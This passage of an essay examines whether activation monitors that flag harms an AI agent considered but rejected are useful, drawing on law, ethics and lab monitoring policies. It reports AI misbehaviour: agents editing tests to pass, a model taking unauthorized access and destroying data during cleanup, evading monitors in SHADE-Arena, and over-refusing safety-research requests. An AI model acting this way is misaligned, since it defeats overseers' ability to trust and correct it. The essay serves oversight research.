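
correct flags kept = 0.90 × 95 ≈ 85.5
false flags kept = 0.02 × 12,980 ≈ 259.6

That leaves about 345 flags, a quarter of them correct. People could read them in about 29 hours, compared with nearly 1,100 for the original set. But the system now misses about 14 or 15 of the 100 intended harms instead of 5.

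The result depends on the second reviewer keeping only 2% of false flags. Most false flags are rejected options, which may be the hardest to dismiss. If the reviewer kept 20% of these and 2% of the other false flags, about 2,500 flags would remain and only 3.4% of them would be correct. This could easily happen if both reviewers made the same mistakes, for instance by responding to alarming words.

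A reviewer that reads only the text has the opposite weakness. It would probably dismiss most rejected options, because nothing harmful appears in the transcript, but it would dismiss silent intentions for the same reason, and those are the main reason to read activations. The second stage needs evidence that the text doesn't contain, and resampling could supply it. Rerunning all 13,075 flagged turns 300 times each would take about 3.9 million runs, nearly four times the number of turns the agent originally took. Rerunning only the 345 left after the text review would take a more manageable 104,000 or so, but it would miss any intention the text reviewer had already dismissed.

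### A direct test

Researchers have tried most of these methods separately, but none of the studies described here measures how often a monitor flags options that experiments have shown the model rejected. Researchers could measure this by adapting the coding agent example. They would give an agent many programming tasks in which editing a test offers a shortcut, but lock the test folder so that no edit succeeds. They would record the activations just before the agent discovers the lock.

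The researchers would label each case by rerunning it with the folder unlocked. If the agent usually edits the test, they would label the edit as intended. If it makes no edit in 300 runs, they would suppress the information that seems to count against the edit and run it 300 more times. If edits then become common, but don't after random changes of the same size, they would label the edit as rejected. If edits stay absent, they would label the edit as merely represented, though they may have suppressed the wrong information. Cases in between would form a separate group, because an agent that edits the test in 30% of runs has neither settled on the edit nor ruled it out.

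Researchers would train the detector on some tasks and test it on new ones, including tasks with a different kind of harm, with its threshold fixed in advance. The test would need controls like Sion's, so that the detector couldn't identify the unchosen option by elimination, and a comparison with a monitor that reads only the text. Some agents should resemble Haralambiev's Fanatic, trained to treat the edit as the right thing to do, so that the detector couldn't succeed by responding only to signs of conflict.

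If the detector flagged none of the 300 rejected edits in the test set, the researchers could conclude that it flags fewer than about 1% of such cases. Labelling those 300 edits would take 180,000 runs, and the random comparisons and the other groups would take more. The researchers could then replace the invented 60% in the table of a million turns with the share the detector flagged.

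## Should a rejected option count against a model, and what should a flag trigger?

If that test shows that a monitor can tell when a coding agent has considered editing a test and rejected the idea, the operator still has to decide whether this counts against the agent and whether to do anything about it.

### The next draw

The most practical reason to track unchosen options is that the model may choose one next time. If an agent has a 0.5% chance of doing harm at each decision of a certain kind, the chance of at least one harmful act in n decisions is

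1 − 0.995^n,

which is 39% for 100 decisions and over 99% for 1,000. In 10,000 decisions, the operator should expect about 50 harmful acts. The other 9,950 logs will look clean, although the agent ran the same risk each time.

Much lower rates can still matter when a model handles millions of requests. Anthropic reports that certain misbehaviours by its model Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It had earlier called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, but warned that rare misaligned actions by such a capable model can be very concerning.

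The calculation assumes that all 10,000 decisions are alike. The average would be the same if the agent always did harm at 50 of them and never at the rest. In that case, the operator would learn little from unchosen options at the 9,950 safe decisions, and would need to know what the 50 dangerous ones have in common. Jones and colleagues allow for this variation by estimating, for each request, the probability that it produces a given bad behaviour. They found that the highest probabilities in a sample grow predictably with sample size. A developer can use this to forecast failures among up to about a thousand times as many requests as it tested.

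How likely a model is to choose an option is different from how easily a monitor can detect that option. A rejected option with a one-in-a-billion chance of being chosen adds almost nothing to the risk, even if a probe detects it perfectly. The operator can't look up the probability of an act that takes hundreds of tokens, but can estimate it by rerunning the decision many times. For this purpose, an activation monitor is mainly a low-compute way to choose which decisions to rerun.

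A defender of tracking can reply that an option may be very unlikely in one situation and likely in another. An agent that leaves a test alone only because a reviewer will check it might edit the test when there is no reviewer. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5's restraint depended partly on signs that the scenario was fake. So a rejected option can point to a real risk even if the model never chooses it in a hundred reruns, but the operator has to find out what the rejection depended on.

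### Near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it, and pilots and air traffic controllers use it to report near misses confidentially. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. Hospitals have similar schemes, in which a nurse might report picking up the wrong drug but noticing before injecting it. Paul Barach and Stephen Small compared such systems in the *British Medical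 Journal* in 2000 and estimated that near misses are 3 to 300 times as common as harmful events.

That abundance is a large part of their value. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 sessions a month, does harm in about one of them and considers harm in about 200. If both rates rise by half, harmful acts go from 1 to 1.5 a month on average, a change nobody could distinguish from chance. Sessions in which it considers harm rise from 200 to 300. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 45, so the operator would notice the change within a month.

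In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for reading a model's written reasoning, which they argue can give early insight into the model's goals and motivations even if the model takes no misaligned action.

But the United crew had actually flown too low. A pilot who considers descending, checks the chart and stays high hasn't had a near miss, and an airline that logged every such thought would mostly record competent flying. The agent that would have edited the test if the folder hadn't been read-only is much more like the United crew, while an agent that rejects the edit for good reasons, and would do so again under pressure, is more like the pilot.

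A rising count is a useful warning only if considered harms and harmful acts tend to rise together, and no study described so far has shown that they do. The count could also rise because more customers are doing security work, because the operator added a list of forbidden actions to the system prompt, or because training made the model more careful. Running the same fixed set of tasks on each new version would rule out the first two explanations but not the third. A new version's activations may also differ enough that the old probe no longer gives comparable scores.

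### Careful agents get more flags

An agent asked to clear out old files has to represent the loss of the user's data if it is to avoid causing it. An agent that deletes whatever is large and old doesn't. Suppose that each works through 10,000 clean-up jobs:

| Agent | Jobs where it considers deleting the only backup | Jobs where it deletes the only backup |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 300 | 1 |
| Careless | 20 | 15 |

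A monitor that flags harmful options an agent considers would raise about 300 flags on the careful agent and 20 on the careless one. An operator who chose the agent with fewer flags would get the one that destroys 15 times as many backups. If developers selected models this way over several generations, they would be favoring models that check less.

The first column should be read with the second, because together they show that the careful agent nearly always rejects the harmful options it considers. But this comparison requires enough harmful acts to count, and operators wanted early warnings for the harms that are too rare or too serious to wait for. If the second column is zero for both agents, the operator has only the flags, and 300 flags against 20 could mean that the first agent is more dangerous or that it is more careful.

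### Guilty thoughts and criminal attempts

Legal systems have long held that people should not be punished for their thoughts, a rule found in a maxim of the Roman jurist Ulpian. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen argued that without this rule, everyone would be a criminal, and people would spend their lives putting one another on trial for offences that nobody could prove. People also drop most of their bad ideas, and a law that punished them at the first thought would leave them less reason to hold back from acting.

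The difficult cases fall between thinking about a crime and committing it. Under England's Criminal Attempts Act of 1981, a person is guilty of an attempt only after doing something "more than merely preparatory" with the intention of committing the offence. In 1996 the Court of Appeal applied this test to a man a teacher had seen in the boys' toilets of a school where he had no business. His rucksack contained a large knife, rope and masking tape. The court had little doubt about his intention, but he hadn't approached any pupil, and it quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment.

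The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which has influenced many US states, draws the line earlier. It requires a "substantial step" that is strong evidence of a criminal purpose, and the man with the rope might well have been guilty under it. But it also provides a defence for people who abandon the crime completely and voluntarily. The defence doesn't cover people who stop because the crime is harder than they expected, because they are now more likely to be caught, or because they are waiting for a better moment.

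This is close to the distinction between a rejected option and an intended one. An agent that gives up on editing a test because the folder is read-only, or because it learns that a reviewer will look at the change, would not have that defence.

These rules limit only what the state may punish. A school can still ban the man with the rope, and the police can watch him. Stephen's point about proof is also weaker for AI agents, because an operator can rerun the same moment hundreds of times to see how often the agent goes ahead, which no court can do with a defendant.

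Other objections to policing thought don't depend on how hard it is to prove what someone thought. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states sometimes restrict how people act on their beliefs, but never restrict freedom of thought. The legal scholar Gabriel Mendlow argued in 2018 that a state may punish only the kinds of wrong it would be entitled to stop by direct force, and that people have a right against forcible manipulation of their minds. If so, punishing a thought would be unjust even with perfect evidence of it. Many people would add that reading someone's thoughts without consent wrongs them, even if they never find out and nobody acts on the result. This is a practical concern now that brain implants can pick up fragments of inner speech.

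Whether a model can be wronged in this way depends on whether it has interests. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain about whether Claude has experiences or interests that matter morally. If Claude has none, monitoring its activations does not wrong it. If it has some, Mendlow's argument would count more heavily against training on its internal states than against reading them, because training changes them. Users have interests either way, and a reviewer who opens a flagged session will read what they wrote.

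### Would a good agent have had the thought?

Some philosophers have judged temptation more harshly when asking what it reveals about a person's character, which is a separate question from what the state may punish.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle ranks the temperate person, who has no bad appetites, above the continent person, who has them but resists, though both do the right thing. On this view, a rejected option can count against an agent even if the agent acted faultlessly. The difference also matters in practice, because someone who has to resist temptation may fail when it is stronger.

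John McDowell developed the idea in two papers of the late 1970s. In McDowell's account, once a virtuous person sees what a situation requires, the attractions of a bad act are "silenced" and don't count as reasons at all, rather than being outweighed. Critics object that this makes some virtues hard to understand. It is hard to say what is brave about facing a danger that counts for nothing, and Aristotle himself wrote that a brave person with a good life feels pain at the prospect of losing it.

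McDowell thinks the temperate person should vividly appreciate the pleasure they are passing up but feel no pull toward it. A probe that finds "edit the test" in a model's activations therefore can't distinguish an option silenced in this way from one that was outweighed, but a change in the incentives might. An operator could raise the reward for passing the tests, step by step, and rerun the task. A model that had merely outweighed the edit should start making it at some point, whereas the reward should make no difference if the edit never had any pull.

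Bernard Williams went further than McDowell in suggesting that the thought itself can be a fault. In 1973 he described people who regard certain acts as unthinkable and would find it dishonourable even to treat them as alternatives. A few years later he imagined a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man is moved by the thought that she is his wife and that it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife, Williams says he has had "one thought too many". The extra thought is a moral justification rather than a temptation. An agent might have a similar fault if it leaves a hospital's records alone only after checking whether its instructions permit it to delete them.

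One common reply is that a person can work out such principles in calm reflection without consulting them at the moment of rescue. Another is that people whose work requires them to understand a harmful act can't do that work if they find the act unthinkable. A locksmith has to think like a burglar, and an agent that guards passwords needs a good representation of how someone would steal them.

Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman found some evidence that ordinary people exclude immoral acts by default. In experiments published in 2017, they asked people whether various acts, including immoral and irrational ones, were possible. People who had to answer quickly were more likely to call immoral acts impossible than people who had time to reflect. Phillips and Cushman concluded that people automatically leave such acts out when they think of what could happen, and add them back by reasoning.

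If people work this way, a harmful option that turns up in a model during a routine task might signal something unusual. But the participants had just read a description of each act and must have represented it in their minds to classify it, so the experiments don't show how often such acts come to mind unprompted. In the experiments on slips of the tongue, obscene phrases apparently did come to mind for people who had no wish to say them.

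Philippa Foot's *Virtues and Vices* (1978) offers a more useful test, which is to ask what makes it hard to act well. If someone finds it hard to be honest because they are poor, their honesty is all the more to their credit, but if other people's money tempts them in any circumstances, their honesty is incomplete. By this standard, considering and rejecting an edit to a test should not count against an agent that has just had twenty failed repairs and an angry message from the user. The same thought would be more worrying at the start of an easy task, with nothing in the prompt to suggest it.

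*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a definition of misalignment from a document Anthropic published in August 2026. The definition treats misalignment as a property of a computation, which "need not be observable". A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution. The constitution is the document in which Anthropic describes the behaviour it wants from the model.

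A harmless output doesn't clear a model under this definition. But a harmful option in the activations doesn't condemn it either, because a reasonable person wouldn't object to a computation that represents a harm in order to avoid it. They might well object to one that drops the harm only because somebody is watching. (thezvi would also require that the person still find the computation unjustified on reflection, since there are sometimes good reasons to break a rule.)

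### Four ways to use a flag

Operators can act on a flag before settling every question about the model's character. They can block the output, send the case to a reviewer, log it for statistics or use it in training. A mistake does far more harm in some of these uses than in others.

A false alarm that blocks an output wastes whatever the agent would have done next. Let p be the probability that a flagged output is harmful, C the cost of blocking a harmless one, and H the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking is worthwhile if

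p > C / (C + H).

If a mistaken block wastes 10 minutes and a harmful act takes 1,000 minutes to repair, p has to exceed about 1% for blocking to be worthwhile. In the example of a million turns, only 0.7% of the flags were correct, so blocking falls just short. If the repair would take 10,000 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and blocking every flagged turn would be worthwhile even though more than 99% of the blocks would be mistakes. Anthropic accepts a similar tradeoff with Claude Fable 5, which it released with safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity. A small group of trusted partners gets the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted.

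Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if it is easy to discard a suspicious action and have the model try again. That works when the action itself is suspicious. If the monitor flags an option the model didn't choose, trying again can make a harmful action more likely. In the example with two files, suppose the agent names the program file, and the operator discards that choice because the monitor also detected the test edit as an option. The agent had already settled on the program file, but the next draw has a 4.7% chance of naming the test file. Before blocking an action because of a rejected option, an operator needs evidence that the agent is likely to go ahead with the harm later, and a safer way to get a replacement than drawing again from the same point.

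More false alarms are acceptable when a flag leads to human review, because each one takes a few minutes of someone's time and some of the user's privacy. The flags need only contain real problems much more often than a random sample would. The number of reviewers limits how many flags can be checked. According to thezvi, Anthropic's staff manually review about 50 cases a week from the monitors that read its models' text during internal use. At that pace, reviewing the 13,075 flags from a million turns would take five years, and reviewing the 345 that survived the second stage would take seven weeks. Anthropic's own second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but on two of the company's tests it also discarded most of the real cases.

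With logging, a single false alarm costs almost nothing. What matters is that the monitor's error rates stay the same over time. If it flags a share t of the sessions in which the model considered a harm and a share f of the others, the operator can estimate

true rate = (share of sessions flagged − f) / (t − f).

If t is 60% and f is 1%, and the monitor flags 3% of sessions one month and 4% the next, the estimated true rate rises from 3.4% to 5.1%. But if f had risen to 2% in the second month, the true rate would still be 3.4%, and only the monitor would have changed. An operator who wants to publish such a trend therefore has to keep measuring t and f on cases with known answers. Reruns are the best source of these cases.

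Logs of completed acts have already proved useful. While training a coding agent to make all its tests pass, OpenAI had a monitor read the agent's reasoning, actions and outputs. The record showed two large spikes, each from a newly discovered trick that affected nearly all of the agent's training environments. Nobody has published a comparable record of tricks that an agent considered and rejected.

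Training on flags needs the best evidence of the four, because a mistake in training affects every later session, while a mistaken block affects only one. If the monitor often flags rejected options, penalizing each flag would teach the model not to represent harms, including those it needs to represent in order to avoid them. Training could conceivably do the same kind of damage as removing "France" from Claude's earlier layers, though nobody has tested this for harmful acts. Before using a flag in training, a developer would need to know that the flag was correct, that the agent would have gone ahead, and why.

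### What laboratories say about training on reasoning

Training a model against a monitor can make that monitor less informative, so several laboratories try not to base rewards on the material they monitor.

Most of their public statements concern written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, explain why it is worth protecting. Reasoning models are usually rewarded for their final answer, and the reasoning affects the reward only by contributing to that answer. The reasoning can therefore contain things that the model has learned not to show in its output, such as an intention to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues note that the reward doesn't depend directly on activations either, so the case for leaving written reasoning alone applies to internal signals too.

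Directly supervising the reasoning might make some models safer, so they don't propose an absolute ban on it. They think a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of visibility if the supervision greatly improved a model's alignment. They ask developers to measure how well monitors can follow their models' reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release.

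OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* similarly describes monitoring a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, and warns that changes in training could remove that advantage. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, call this monitoring an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. OpenAI also presents it as one layer among several, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and automated code review. This is sensible because a model can represent much that it doesn't write down.

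According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic does not train against any monitor that reads Claude's reasoning or activations, with two exceptions in the training of Mythos Preview. In the first, Anthropic deliberately used some example conversations from earlier models, which were selected by filters that could see the reasoning. The second was an error that exposed reasoning to the code that calculates rewards.

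The company acts on what its monitors find, but indirectly. It treats the monitors like a test set, the data that researchers hold back to check a finished model. When a monitor turns up a problem, staff build a small separate evaluation that reproduces it and test fixes on that. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. For subtler problems, staff also want to understand the cause first. When Claude began refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research, they traced the refusals to an imbalance between two training datasets and corrected it without training on any safety research requests. They have left some issues alone, including whistleblowing by the model, because they haven't done this work.

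During early internal use of Mythos Preview, staff saw the model give itself access it shouldn't have and destroy things while cleaning up. Anthropic responded with new training tasks that elicit such acts and penalise them. The tasks don't reward finishing the job, because doing so might encourage the model to do the same things less visibly. The penalty is based on what the model does, without input from the monitors.

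A flag on a rejected option could prompt developers to check the training environment rather than penalise the model. If a scan shows that an agent considers editing the tests far more often in one environment than in others, the developer can check whether the tests there are broken and repair them, so that the model can complete the task honestly. Even this influences later models somewhat, as both Korbak and colleagues and thezvi warn, because developers keep the changes that make the flags go away.

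Keeping to the policy has proved harder than stating it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that the error had affected about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes (the practice runs that earn rewards) for Mythos Preview, all of them in computer use, office work and a few science and mathematics environments. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. By August the company had found more leaks. The estimates that thezvi quotes are lower bounds on the share of episodes affected:

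| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The leak's effect on the models is hard to determine. In SHADE-Arena, which gives models secret side tasks in simulated workplaces, Mythos Preview completed the side task unnoticed in about 3.8% of runs with long reasoning, compared with roughly none for earlier models. In April, Anthropic thought it plausible that the leak had contributed. By August, according to thezvi, it believed the leak had made the model's reasoning substantially harder for monitors to follow. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, which could explain part of the change.

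Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists earlier incidents with Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 and argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after the first error in Opus 4.6. thezvi is also critical but credits the company for disclosing mistakes it could have kept quiet.

At least one of these leaks came from a miscommunication between staff, and others came from code that passed along text it should have removed. None began with a decision to penalise Claude's reasoning. A developer who means only to log activation flags could make the same kind of mistake, so it would need to check throughout training that the flags never reach the code that calculates rewards.
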